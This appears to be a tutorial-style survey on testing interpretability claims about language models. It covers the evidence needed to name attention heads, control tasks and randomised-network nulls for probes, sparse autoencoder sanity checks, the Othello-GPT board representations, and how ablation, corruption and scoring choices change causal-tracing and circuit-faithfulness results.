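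The name describes these heads better as a group than individually. When Gema and colleagues ranked heads by activation patching instead, only 2 of the top 10 were the same in Qwen3-8B and 3 in Gemma-3-12B. Removing the heads also harmed literal copying in five of the six models, so they are not specific to answers that need interpretation. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, heads chosen by the old copying score mattered more than these in Gemma-3 and OLMo-3.1.

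Pinier and colleagues give a sharper warning about naming heads by what they attend to. They called a head a "novelty" head if it attended to the symbol that occurs only once in a pattern. Almost half of all heads in their 17 models met this criterion, so the label distinguishes very little. In Llama-3.1-70B, removing the 800 heads with the strongest novelty pattern left accuracy at 63.5%, well above the accuracy after removing 800 random heads. The model can still solve most of the puzzles without these heads, even though attending to the unique symbol looks like a way to solve them. The researchers state that their labels describe attention profiles, not functions.

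### Subtracting a simpler pattern

Sometimes a head appears to have a sophisticated role because the test sentences always place the important word in the same position. In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) looked for heads that help a model distinguish the meanings of an ambiguous word, such as "lamb", which is food in "marinated lamb" and an animal in "friendly lamb". In the smallest Pythia model (14M parameters), head (3,2) directed 0.76 of its attention from "lamb" to the word that determines its meaning. This attention grew during training as the model got better at separating the meanings.

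The deciding word always came immediately before the noun, so a head that always attends to the previous word would look the same as one that picks out the deciding word. Rivière and Trott therefore measured each head's average attention to the previous word and subtracted it from the head's attention to the deciding word. If that average were 0.60, for example, only 0.16 of head (3,2)'s attention would need another explanation. By the end of training, head (3,2) was the only head in its layer that gave significantly more attention to the deciding word than it gave to previous words in general.

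The researchers then separated the two words, as in "friendly sort of lamb". Head (3,2) now attended mainly to "of". Head (3,1) still attended to "friendly", even though it had failed the subtraction test at the end of training. Subtracting an average evidently can't rule out a previous-word head that attends more strongly from some words than from others. Moving the deciding word is a better test because the two explanations then predict attention to different words.

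Head (3,1) did not cover cases where a verb settled the meaning, as in "He swung the bat". Other heads attended to the verb in those cases. But several heads in the 410-million-parameter model handled changes in both position and part of speech, so a general role is more plausible there.

Ablation would not have revealed the problem with head (3,2). Rivière and Trott measured performance by how well the model's vectors predicted people's judgements of whether two uses of a word were related. In the small model, removing heads (3,1) and (3,2), separately or together, lowered performance, as a percentage of the original, by about 21 points more than removing other heads from the same layer. A previous-word head is useful when the previous word contains the answer. In the larger model, the difference was less than one point, and there was no difference in the best-performing layer. Removing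 the heads with the most general attention patterns therefore had the least effect, perhaps because other heads do similar work.

None of these tests establishes that the heads deal with ambiguity. The researchers note that the heads might attend from "pork" to "marinated" in the same way, although "pork" has only one relevant meaning.

### A checklist for accepting a role name

The evidence required to justify an attention head's name depends on what the name implies. Saying that a head "attends from pronouns to the right noun in news text" requires only the first four checks below. Saying that it "resolves pronouns" also requires the next three.

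1. Write the narrowest description that the original score supports, and count how many heads in the model meet the same criterion.
2. Examine a random sample of ordinary text as well as the head's strongest examples. Record what share of its activity the description covers.
3. Think of the simplest rule that would produce the same pattern, such as attending to the previous word or the latest subject. Write sentences in which that rule and the proposed role predict attention to different words.
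4. Change the wording, the subject matter and the model. If the pattern disappears, include the conditions in the name.
5. Measure what the head writes as well as where it attends.
6. Ablate the head and measure the ability in the name, not a convenient substitute for it. Compare the result with random heads from the same layers, and spare heads that have a known rival role.
7. Test a case in which the role predicts no effect, such as a true statement for a head that supposedly suppresses false ones.
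8. If the name implies that the head carries a reusable instruction, move its output to another prompt. Include a control with the same computation and a positive control that resembles the real test as closely as possible.

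## Comparing a finding with an untrained network or an arbitrary task

Comparing an attention head with random heads shows whether it stands out within its own model, but not whether the same analysis would return an equally good result where there is nothing to find. To check this, researchers need a null, a case that they know lacks the claimed structure. They can change the network, for instance by replacing its trained weights with random numbers, or the task, for instance by giving words arbitrary labels.

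### Control tasks for probes

Suppose a probe predicts a word's part of speech from its vector with 97% accuracy. The model may have inferred the part of speech from the sentence, or the vector may only identify the word, and the probe may have learned from its training examples that "dog" is a noun.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can memorise. In their control task, each word in the vocabulary gets a random label and keeps it wherever it appears. If "dog" draws tag 17 out of 45, every "dog" has tag 17. The language model had no reason to learn these labels, so a probe has to recognise each word and memorise its label. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

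$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

Hewitt and Liang probed the first layer of ELMo, a language model built from BiLSTMs.

| Probe | Part of speech (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

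The large probe beat the linear one by 0.1 points on the real task, but it learned arbitrary labels almost as well as real ones. Its 97.3% accuracy is therefore weak evidence about ELMo. On a second task, finding the word that each word depends on, a probe of the same size scored 92.3%. It scored 93.0% on the control version, in which each word always attaches to itself, to the first word or to the last word. Shrinking the hidden layer made the part-of-speech probe more selective with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, the most popular way of limiting probes at the time, did not reliably help.

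Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were 97.2% accurate on ELMo's first layer and 96.6% on its second, but their selectivity was 26.0 on the first and 31.4 on the second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity may be easier to read from the first layer, which would explain its small lead in accuracy.

A control task has to give each word the same random label every time it appears. If researchers gave each occurrence a new random label, no probe could predict the labels in new text, and every probe would look selective.

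### Objections to selectivity

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks are too unlike language. "Love" is a noun in some sentences and a verb in others, but in the control task it always has the same label, so the best system for that task is a lookup table that guesses the most common label for unknown words. The control task therefore differs from part-of-speech tagging in more than whether its labels are meaningful. A probe could be selective because nouns have similar vectors, even if those vectors didn't depend on the rest of the sentence.

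*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether accuracy on a control task comes only from the probe. Some vectors make words easier to recognise than others do, so the representation contributes too. The paper's own probing method scored 74.48% on the control task, 19.80 points below its score on real parts of speech. That gap would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other experiments suggested otherwise.

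*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how compactly one can describe the labels using the vectors. This penalises a probe that needs a lot of memorisation, even if it ends up accurate. According to the paper, these probes don't need the tuning that selective probes do.

Barez and colleagues still present selectivity as the standard check, and it remains useful if the control labels match the shortcut that a probe might take. For example, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes on internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning to predict which states would work when patched. Patches from early positions succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The study therefore shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the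 main results beat this control, by an average of 0.28 in a Llama model and 0.26 in a Qwen model, on a scale where chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1.

Even a perfect control task would only show that information is decodable, not that the model uses it. The residual stream carries each token's identity through the network, so a probe may recover a word's part of speech at a layer even if no later component uses it.

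### The randomised-network test

Researchers can also keep the real labels and randomise the network. An appendix to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns this comparison into a statistical test that works for any method with a score:

1. Choose the score, such as a probe's accuracy on new text or a circuit's faithfulness.
2. Run the analysis on the trained network and record the score, *T*.
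3. Build *B* networks with the same architecture and fresh random weights.
4. Repeat the whole analysis on each one, including any training or searching, and record the scores *T*₁ to *T*_B.
5. Count the random networks that scored at least as high as the trained one, and compute

$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of random networks with } T_b\ge T}{B+1}$$

A small *p* means the trained network's score would be unusual for a random network. Adding 1 to the top and bottom of the fraction keeps the rate of false alarms at or below the chosen limit for any *B*. With *B* = 20, if no random network matches the trained one, *p* is 1/21, or 0.048, just below the usual limit of 0.05. If one does, *p* is 2/21, or 0.095, and the finding fails. With *B* = 100, the finding passes if up to four random networks match the trained one, since 5/101 is 0.0495.

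The paper applied this test to sentiment in BERT. It averaged the token vectors at each layer for each of 1,000 sentences from film reviews, then trained a linear probe on each layer's averages to tell positive sentences from negative ones. It did the same with 100 randomised BERTs. The probes did far better than guessing at every layer of the trained BERT, but their results were not statistically distinguishable from those for the random networks at any layer.

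The probe's accuracy on these sentences is not evidence that BERT learned anything about sentiment. An average of random vectors still depends on which words are in the sentence, so a probe can predict sentiment from words like "awful". BERT may still represent sentiment, and the trained network's advantage did grow towards the later layers.

Part-of-speech probes gave a more mixed result. With 500 sentences and 100 random networks, only BERT's middle layers did better than the null. The paper warns against concluding that the other layers lack part-of-speech information, because much of that information is already available from the tokens and remains after they pass through random layers.

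A third experiment predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names in Pythia-160m. The random networks kept the trained token embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer. These embeddings alone gave an R² (the share of variation explained) of about 0.45, and R² fell to about 0.38 after the random layers. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the end of the network the difference was about 25 times the null's standard deviation. Researchers should report the size of a difference as well as *p*, because even a modest improvement can be far too large to attribute to chance.

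### Choosing a null

Comparing a finding with a network that has random weights rules out only one alternative explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists several other nulls, and the table adds control tasks and predictors that use only the text.

| Null | Question |
|---|---|
| Random weights throughout | Could the architecture and the input produce this score without training? |
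| Random layers with trained embeddings | Was the information already in the token vectors? |
| One block with random weights | Does the result depend on what this block learned? |
| Partly trained network | Had the structure formed by this point in training? |
| Random rotation of the activations | Does the result depend on particular neurons or axes? |
| Shuffled labels | Would the analysis find a link between unrelated things? |
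| Control task | Could the probe have memorised a label for each word? |
| Predictor that uses only the text | Does the wording give the answer away? |

A badly chosen null can make the test worthless. Rotating the activations can't reveal a weak linear probe, because the probe can undo the rotation by changing its weights. Shuffling the labels would not have revealed the problem with the sentiment result either, because the trained and random BERT both preserve information about the words and so would both beat shuffled labels.

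Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, recommends comparing probes with predictors that never use the language model. The best score from simple features of the input is the floor, and the best score possible from the full input is the ceiling. The share of the gap that a probe recovers is

$$U=\frac{\text{probe score}-\text{floor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{floor}}$$

Earlier researchers had reported that Llama-2 represents the locations of places. Garg predicted the same locations from short runs of letters in the names and got an R² of 0.61 for places around the world. The published probe for the 70-billion-parameter model scored 0.91, which closes 77% of the gap between the letters and a perfect score, (0.91 − 0.61)/(1 − 0.61), so the model clearly adds information beyond the letters. For places in New York City, where names often contain boroughs or numbers, the letters scored 0.33, compared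 with 0.22 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.36 for the larger one. The probes are therefore not evidence that the models have a map of the city.

The same check strengthened a finding about truth. Published probes trained on true and false comparisons of numbers were 97% accurate on statements about Spanish–English translations. A predictor trained on the wording of the number statements scored 49% on the translations, no better than chance.

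### Testing many heads at once

When researchers search many components for the best one, a null for a single probe isn't enough. If none of BERT's 144 heads has a certain pattern, about seven will still pass a test for it at the 5% level, on average. If the tests are independent, the probability that at least one head passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁴⁴, or 99.9%, so a researcher who reports only the best head will almost always report a false positive.

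The Bonferroni correction divides the limit on *p* by the number of tests. With 144 heads, a head passes only if its *p* is below 0.05/144, or about 0.00035, which keeps the chance of any false positive at 5% or less. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is less strict because it instead limits the expected share of false positives among the heads that pass, so it suits a search for candidates to test further. If 20 heads passed without any correction and most of the 144 had no real pattern, about a third of the 20 would probably be false positives.

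Combining Bonferroni with the randomised-network test requires many random networks. The smallest possible *p* with *B* random networks is 1/(*B* + 1), so reaching 0.00035 takes at least 2,879. Fewer are needed if the search is repeated in each random network and only its best head is kept. If the trained network's best head beats the best heads of 20 random networks, *p* is 0.048, which already accounts for the search. This method also avoids matching heads between networks.

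### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

Researchers often judge a sparse autoencoder by whether people or language models can describe the items in its dictionary. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether being able to describe these items shows that the underlying model learned something. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised versions of the same models. For 100 dictionary items at a time, they asked a language model to describe each item from texts that activated it. In a separate prompt, they asked the language model to use the description to judge whether highlighted words in other texts activated the item.

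In many settings, trained and random models got similar scores. As a further control, Heap and colleagues gave the trained model a new random vector every time a token appeared, and scores fell to near chance. The method can therefore detect a lack of structure, but a random transformer still has structure when its input is ordinary text.

A random layer can preserve sparsity already present in its input. Suppose the input is a vector *x* = *Dz*, where *z* lists how active each concept is and is mostly zeros, and the columns of *D* are the concepts' directions. Multiplying by a random matrix *W* gives *Wx* = (*WD*)*z*, which changes the directions but leaves the same few concepts active. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random nonlinear layers can make activations look sparser than their inputs. They left open which effect matters more in random transformers.

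The dictionaries did differ in the range of tokens their items responded to, which the standard scores did not reflect. In the trained models, items in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as expected of more abstract concepts, whereas items in the random models mostly responded to one token or a few at every depth. An item that is active only on the word "because" is easy to describe, so it gets a high score.

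Other experiments have found differences between trained and random networks. Bricken and colleagues found in 2023 that description scores separated trained from random one-layer transformers, and Heap and colleagues also saw a larger gap in their smallest models. Karvonen and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues reply that chess differs from language because a useful chess concept, such as a knight fork, need not be rare as a word like "serendipitous" is.

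One could also object that a random network preserves the structure of its input, so a dictionary that describes this structure is correct. Heap and colleagues accept this possibility and do not claim that sparse autoencoders fail to find learned features in trained models. An earlier version of the paper was titled "Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers". The current title emphasizes the metrics, which fits the evidence better.

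### Randomising the dictionary instead

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) uses a trained language model but randomizes part of the autoencoder. One baseline fixes the directions of the dictionary items at random values. Another does the same for the weights that determine which texts activate each item. A looser baseline lets each direction change during training, but keeps its cosine similarity with its random starting direction at 0.8 or more (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle).

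Korznikov and colleagues report that these baselines match full training, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for describing items, 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting concepts with a single item, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts. In the editing test, researchers change dictionary items to alter one fact without altering related ones. For example, they try to make the model place Paris in Japan without changing its answer about which language people speak in Paris.

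The claim of a match depends partly on the looser baseline, which leaves room for a lot of learning. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a cosine of up to 0.6 with a new direction at right angles to that point, because √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6. By comparison, two random directions in Gemma-2-2B, whose vectors have 2,304 entries, typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The fully frozen baselines did worse, explaining 58–60% of the variance in the activations, compared with 79% for the looser baseline and 85% for a fully trained autoencoder. On editing, they scored about 0.57–0.63, compared with 0.72–0.74 after full training.

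The result for single items is harder to dismiss because, at one setting, a dictionary with completely random directions detected concepts as well as a trained one. Both scored 0.70, where chance is 0.50. Korznikov and colleagues point out that with tens of thousands of items, some will correlate with any concept by chance. This is the same multiple-comparisons problem as with the 144 heads, but with 73,728 items.

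They also tested autoencoders on artificial vectors with 100 entries, each combining about 20 of 3,200 known directions. Some directions were active much more often than others. All four types of autoencoder explained 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions and the fourth recovered 43%. The fourth type recovered 99.9% in a simpler version where all directions were equally common, so the task is not impossible. These results are stronger evidence than the frozen baselines that an autoencoder can reconstruct its data well without finding the true directions, although real activations may not resemble the artificial ones.

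### What a random network shares with a trained one

A transformer with random weights has the same architecture as the trained one and receives the same text. Its residual stream still carries token identities forward, and its attention heads still mix information between positions. If researchers keep the trained embeddings, it also has whatever information those embeddings contain about word meanings.

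A trained network can therefore fail the test even though it has learned something relevant. It may have learned to use information that a random network preserves by accident, as could be the case for sentiment in BERT. Both networks would then get the same score, but an intervention would affect their outputs differently.

Passing the test shows that training affected the score, but not that training produced the claimed structure. A trained network could beat random ones at predicting parts of speech because training gives similar words similar vectors, even if the network learned nothing about grammar in context. Comparing it with a network that has trained embeddings but random layers would test for this.

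The way researchers randomise the network also matters. Heap and colleagues found that random networks whose weights had the same mean and variance as the trained weights resembled the trained model more than the model at initialisation did. A finding might therefore stand out against one of these baselines but not the other. Even a well-chosen baseline does little to show which explanation is right when several fit the finding equally well.

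### Othello-GPT and the choice of labels

A null can't correct a poor choice of what to look for, and Othello-GPT is the best-known example. In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an 8×8 board, and each move flips any opposing discs caught in a line between two of the player's own. For *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on lists of moves from 20 million random games. The training data included no rules and no picture of the board, but the model's predicted next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time.

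Li and colleagues trained probes to label each square black, white or empty, to test whether the network tracks the board. Linear probes made many errors, while nonlinear probes, which had a hidden layer, made few. On a random network, the error rates were 26.7–28.9% for linear probes and 25.4–26.4% for nonlinear ones. Linear probes therefore did only slightly better on the trained network than on the random one, while nonlinear probes did much better. Li and colleagues concluded that any representation of the board did not have a simple linear form.

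*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) used the same network but changed the labels, calling a disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. The table gives the range of error rates across layers, with this paper's accuracies converted to errors.

| Study | Probe | Labels | Error rate (%) |
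|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Linear | Black, white, empty | 20.4–23.1 |
| Li and colleagues | Nonlinear | Black, white, empty | 1.7–11.3 |
| Nanda and colleagues | Linear | Black, white, empty | 25.0–37.8 |
| Nanda and colleagues | Nonlinear | Black, white, empty | 1.3–36.6 |
| Nanda and colleagues | Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 0.4–9.1 |

With the labels "mine" and "yours", the best linear probe did better than the best nonlinear probe had done with "black" and "white". A disc's colour is the product *m* × *t*, where *m* is +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", *t* is +1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's, and a product of +1 means black. A nonlinear probe can compute this product, but a linear probe can only add weighted values of *m* and *t*. To get the colour right, it would need a positive weight on *m* on Black's turns and a negative weight on White's. Li and colleagues' measurements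 and their comparison with a random network were sound, but their conclusion about linearity held only for colour labels, which swap between "mine" and "yours" every turn.

Both teams also tested whether the network uses its representation of the board. Li and colleagues adjusted the activations until their nonlinear probe reported a different board. Nanda and colleagues added the "mine" or "yours" direction to the residual stream. Both teams then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. With no intervention, the predictions averaged 2.72 errors per position. Li and colleagues' method reduced this to 0.12, and adding a direction reduced it to 0.10. Since the simpler edit works at least as well, "mine" and "yours" probably describe the network's own representation better.

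The same methods can also find a board representation that a network doesn't use. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) trained smaller versions of Othello-GPT. Linear probes on the first layer were about equally accurate in networks with one, four and eight layers, so the probe results alone could not distinguish these networks. But in the one-layer networks, editing the board representation did not change the next move as it should, while a four-layer network with one head per layer behaved much like the original.

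Even in the original network, the board representation only partly explains the moves. In the second half of a game, the network often identifies the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where the probes can read the full board correctly. Nanda and colleagues suggest that it also uses simpler rules near the end, when few squares are empty. Editing the board representation still changed the network's moves at that stage, with an average of 0.11 errors.

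Li and colleagues report that linear probes were 71–73% accurate on a random network, while Nanda and colleagues report 34–37%. Always answering "empty" would be right about 53% of the time on Li and colleagues' data, so the lower figure may reflect how the probe was trained or scored more than a lack of information. The choice of baseline matters for the old labels, because a linear probe with 75% accuracy is far better than a 35% baseline but only slightly better than a 73% one. It makes little difference for the new labels, where accuracy is above 99% in the best layers.

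Later studies have adopted the new labels, and *MetaOthello* (2026) uses them for its linear probes from the start. Garg tested both sets of labels against a harder null, a predictor that uses who placed each disc but does not compute which discs have flipped. On the black and white labels, this predictor set a floor of 80% accuracy. Garg's linear probe reached only 74%, so its score can be explained without assuming that the network tracks flips. The nonlinear probe reached 89%, recovering 45% of the gap between the floor and a perfect score. On the relative labels, the floor was 81% and the linear probe reached 99%, recovering 92% of the gap. Garg notes that a predictor with rules of thumb for flips would raise the floor and lower these percentages. However, Garg trained the probes on only about 4,700 positions per square, and they might recover more of the gap with more data.

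## Repeating the intervention with other ablations, corruptions and scores

Both Othello-GPT teams edited the network's board representation to test whether the network used it. The result of such an intervention also depends on what researchers put in place of the original activation, how they disturb the prompt and how they score the output. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) compared seven published studies that used interventions and found that no two had made the same choices.

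### Three ways to remove a component

Suppose an attention head's output has two entries. A high first entry makes later layers produce a name, and the second determines which of two names. The head outputs (10, 1) on one prompt and (10, −1) on a matched prompt where the other name is correct. The table shows three ways to ablate the head on the first prompt.

| Ablation | Replacement | Result here | What a fall in performance shows |
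|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zeros | (0, 0) | The model needs something in the head's output, even if it is the same on every prompt |
| Mean | Average output over a set of prompts | (10, 0) | The model needs information that varies across those prompts |
| Resample | Output from another prompt | (10, −1) | The model needs something that differs between the two prompts |

Resample ablation is another name for activation patching. In this example, it would probably do more harm than mean ablation, because it supplies the wrong name instead of no name.

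All three can push a model outside its normal range. A head may never output zeros in ordinary use, so zeroing it can give later layers a residual stream unlike any in training. An average is usually closer to normal but may still match no real output, as with (10, 0) here. A resampled output is real, but it comes from a different prompt than the activations around it, and the model may never produce that combination on its own. Miller and colleagues consider mean and resample ablation more principled than zero ablation because both keep activations closer to their usual range.

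The choice of ablation can change which attention head looks important. In a preliminary 2026 experiment on one layer of the model Gemma-2-2B, zero ablation of head 3 cut the activity of a dictionary item for repeated words by 57%. Mean ablation of the same head raised the item's activity by 7%, and mean ablation of head 2 had the largest effect, an increase of 14%. These figures come from a single run on artificial sequences.

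Miller and colleagues also studied two tiny transformers whose weights come from a compiled program, so the correct circuit is known in advance. One of them reports what share of the characters so far are "x". In this network, a connection from the input to an attention head carries only each token's position, which is the same for every text of the same length. The connection belongs in the circuit under zero ablation, which destroys this information, but can be left out under resample ablation, which replaces it with an identical copy. Earlier researchers had tested three automatic search methods by comparing their results with the circuit for zero ablation, even though the methods use resample ablation, and all three seemed to make mistakes. When the results were compared with the circuit for resample ablation, and all three methods searched over connections, they made no mistakes.

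### Tracing a fact through GPT-2 XL

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used interventions to find where a language model stores facts. They ran GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, on 1,000 factual statements. Their method, causal tracing, has three steps:

1. Run the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", for which it should predict "Seattle", and save all the activations.
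2. Run it again, but add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" before they enter the first layer. The noise has three times the standard deviation of ordinary token vectors, and the model will usually lose the answer.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but put back one saved activation at one token and one layer. Let the rest of the model continue as before.

If *P* is the probability of the right answer in step 1, *P*\* the probability in step 2 and *P*\*(*h*) the probability after restoring activation *h*, then

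$$\text{total effect}=P-P_*,\qquad \text{indirect effect of } h=P_*(h)-P_*$$

With probabilities of 0.90, 0.01 and 0.41, for example, the total effect is 0.89 and the indirect effect is 0.40.

On average, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points, almost half of the loss. When Meng and colleagues restored the outputs of MLPs and attention modules separately, the recovery at that token peaked at 6.6 points for MLPs and 1.6 for attention.

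In a further test, Meng and colleagues restored the residual stream at an early layer but held the later MLP outputs at that token at their noisy values. Restoring the lowest layers now had little effect, while restoring higher layers worked nearly as well as before. Holding the attention outputs fixed did not produce this pattern. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about a subject while the model processes the subject's last token, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt.

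They tested this idea with ROME, a method that changes the weights of a single MLP layer to replace one fact with another. ROME produced the new answer for 99.8% of the facts in a standard test. According to *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024), the later editing methods MEMIT, AlphaEdit and PMET also build on the idea that early and middle MLP layers play a decisive role in recalling facts.

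### Changing the corruption and the score

In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) repeated causal tracing with a different way of corrupting the prompt. They replaced the subject with a similar one instead of adding noise, for example changing "The Eiffel Tower is in" to "The Colosseum is in". They used 145 pairs of prompts and restored the MLP outputs of a window of five neighbouring layers at a time. The effect had a clear peak around layer 16 of GPT-2 XL when they used noise, but the peak was hardly noticeable when they replaced the subject. Across several window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with replacement.

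We should expect some of this difference. "The Colosseum" still identifies the subject as a famous building, so restoring an activation can add only what distinguishes the two buildings. Noise removes both kinds of information. But Zhang and Nanda also suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal mechanisms, and they found some evidence of this in GPT-2 small.

The evidence comes from the task that Mahale used, in which the repeated name is "John" and the right answer is "Mary". Certain heads near the end of the network copy the right name, giving it an average attention weight of 0.58 on ordinary prompts. When the researchers added noise to the second "John", these heads gave 0.26 to one name and 0.21 to the other. When the researchers replaced the second "John" with "Mary", the heads kept their usual pattern but switched names. Restoring the outputs of some earlier heads repaired the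 model's preference for the right name after replacement, but only partly after noise. Still, Zhang and Nanda do not claim that results obtained with noise are wrong. On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, replacement gave a sharper peak than noise.

The choice of score also affects the result. Meng and colleagues measured the probability of the right answer, while other researchers use the logit difference, which is the right answer's logit minus a wrong answer's. Logits are the numbers that the softmax turns into token probabilities. If an intervention raises the right answer's logit by 1 and leaves the others alone, the logit difference always rises by 1, but a probability of 0.5 rises to 0.73 and a probability of 0.001 rises only to 0.0027. A component that provides only part of what the model needs to recover the answer may therefore have little effect on the probability, even when it clearly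 raises the logit difference.

The table shows how this affects the claim that the subject's last token is special. Each figure is the total effect at that token divided by the total effect at the subject's middle tokens.

| Corruption | Probability | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing the subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Adding noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

When the corruption is noise and the score is the logit difference, the middle tokens together matter more than the last one. The last token looks dominant only when the score is probability.

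Restoring several layers together also makes the peak look sharper. Zhang and Nanda found that restoring windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers gave peaks 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the sum of the effects of restoring each layer separately. This may be because neighbouring layers work together, or because restoring a whole block stops noisy information from getting back in. A high peak is therefore evidence about the whole block, not about its middle layer.

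### Editing the layer that tracing finds

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether editing works best in the layer where causal tracing locates a fact, as it should if tracing shows where the fact is stored. For each of 652 facts that GPT-J knew, they measured the tracing effect at a layer and how well ROME could insert a false answer there. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model, the correlation was −0.13, so edits were slightly less successful for facts with larger tracing effects there. The correlation was close to zero in most other layers.

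The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. However, ROME scored above 96% on average in every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation left for tracing to explain. Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In these experiments, the layer explained only 58.5% of the variance on average, but tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

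The largest improvement came when they edited the model to give the right answer despite noise on the subject, which is the situation in causal tracing. Tracing and ordinary editing therefore seem to measure different things. Tracing finds activations that carry enough information to restore an answer, whereas editing finds weights that can change the answer. An edit in one layer may override information that other layers contribute. Successful edits in several middle layers are consistent with Meng and colleagues' earlier suggestion that any middle MLP layer could store a given fact, but the results contradict the idea that tracing an individual fact shows which layer to edit.

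More recent work gives further reasons for caution about assigning a fact to one place. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* that a component's causal effect varies with the prompt and the corruption, so it is not a fixed property. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) found in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* that a model can use different circuits for different wordings of a task. They warn that interventions, including edits to a model's knowledge, may fail on untested wordings. Neither team's experiments involved factual recall, so they support caution more than any new account of where facts are located.

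The best-supported part of the original finding is that middle-layer MLP outputs at the subject's tokens carry information that helps restore the answer. How concentrated this information is depends on the corruption, the score and the number of layers restored. None of these experiments shows that a fact is stored only in those layers.

### Scoring the indirect-object circuit

Circuits raise the same problem on a larger scale, because testing one means ablating everything outside it. The most studied example is the circuit Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small for indirect object identification, the task with Mary and John. In their account, some heads detect the repeated name. Heads in layers 7 and 8 then write a signal that steers later heads away from that name, and heads in layers 9 to 11 copy the other name to the end of the sentence.

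Faithfulness measures how much of the model's behaviour the circuit reproduces. If *m* is the average logit difference, one common formula is

$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{m(\text{circuit})-m(\text{empty circuit})}{m(\text{full model})-m(\text{empty circuit})}$$

The empty circuit is the model with everything ablated. If the full model scores 4, the empty circuit 1 and the circuit 3.4, faithfulness is (3.4 − 1)/(4 − 1) = 0.8. With another type of ablation, the empty circuit might score −2 and the same circuit 1.6, so faithfulness would be (1.6 + 2)/(4 + 2) = 0.6. The circuit is the same in both cases, but the ablated components supply different values to it.

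Wang and colleagues used a simpler formula that divides the circuit's score by the full model's without subtracting the empty circuit's score. In the example, this would give 0.85 and 0.40, so the gap between the two ablations would be more than twice as large. Readers need to know which formula a paper uses before comparing its percentage with another paper's.

Faithfulness can also be above 1, if the circuit leaves out components that work against the right answer, or below 0, if the circuit favours the wrong answer more than the empty circuit does. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a score of 3.48 for a circuit in Pythia-70m and 0.07 for one in a Gemma model. The best score is 1, so 3.48 is a worse match than 0.8 would be.

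Wang and colleagues reported a score of 87% for the indirect-object circuit. To measure it, they replaced the outputs of heads outside the circuit with average outputs, and also ablated the circuit's own heads at token positions where they were not supposed to act. Miller and colleagues changed these and other choices.

| Change | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate individual connections instead of whole heads | Higher, with a median well above 100% |
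| Use outputs from another prompt instead of averages | Lower |
| Ignore token positions when defining the circuit | Lower |
| Use more prompts to compute the averages | Higher |
| Compute a percentage for each prompt, then average | Higher |

The first row matters most because Wang and colleagues' hypothesis specified which heads send information to which others. Ablating whole heads leaves every connection between the circuit's heads intact, including those outside the hypothesis. Ablating connections tests the hypothesis more closely, and the circuit then favors the right name more strongly than the full model does. Miller and colleagues say that such a score would have made Wang and colleagues much less confident and might have led them to include different connections.

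### Scores for single prompts

The average also hides large differences between prompts. Miller and colleagues found that the middle half of the scores could span up to 50 percentage points, and a few prompts scored tens of thousands of percent. They worried that the circuit looks faithful on average only because very high and very low scores cancel out.

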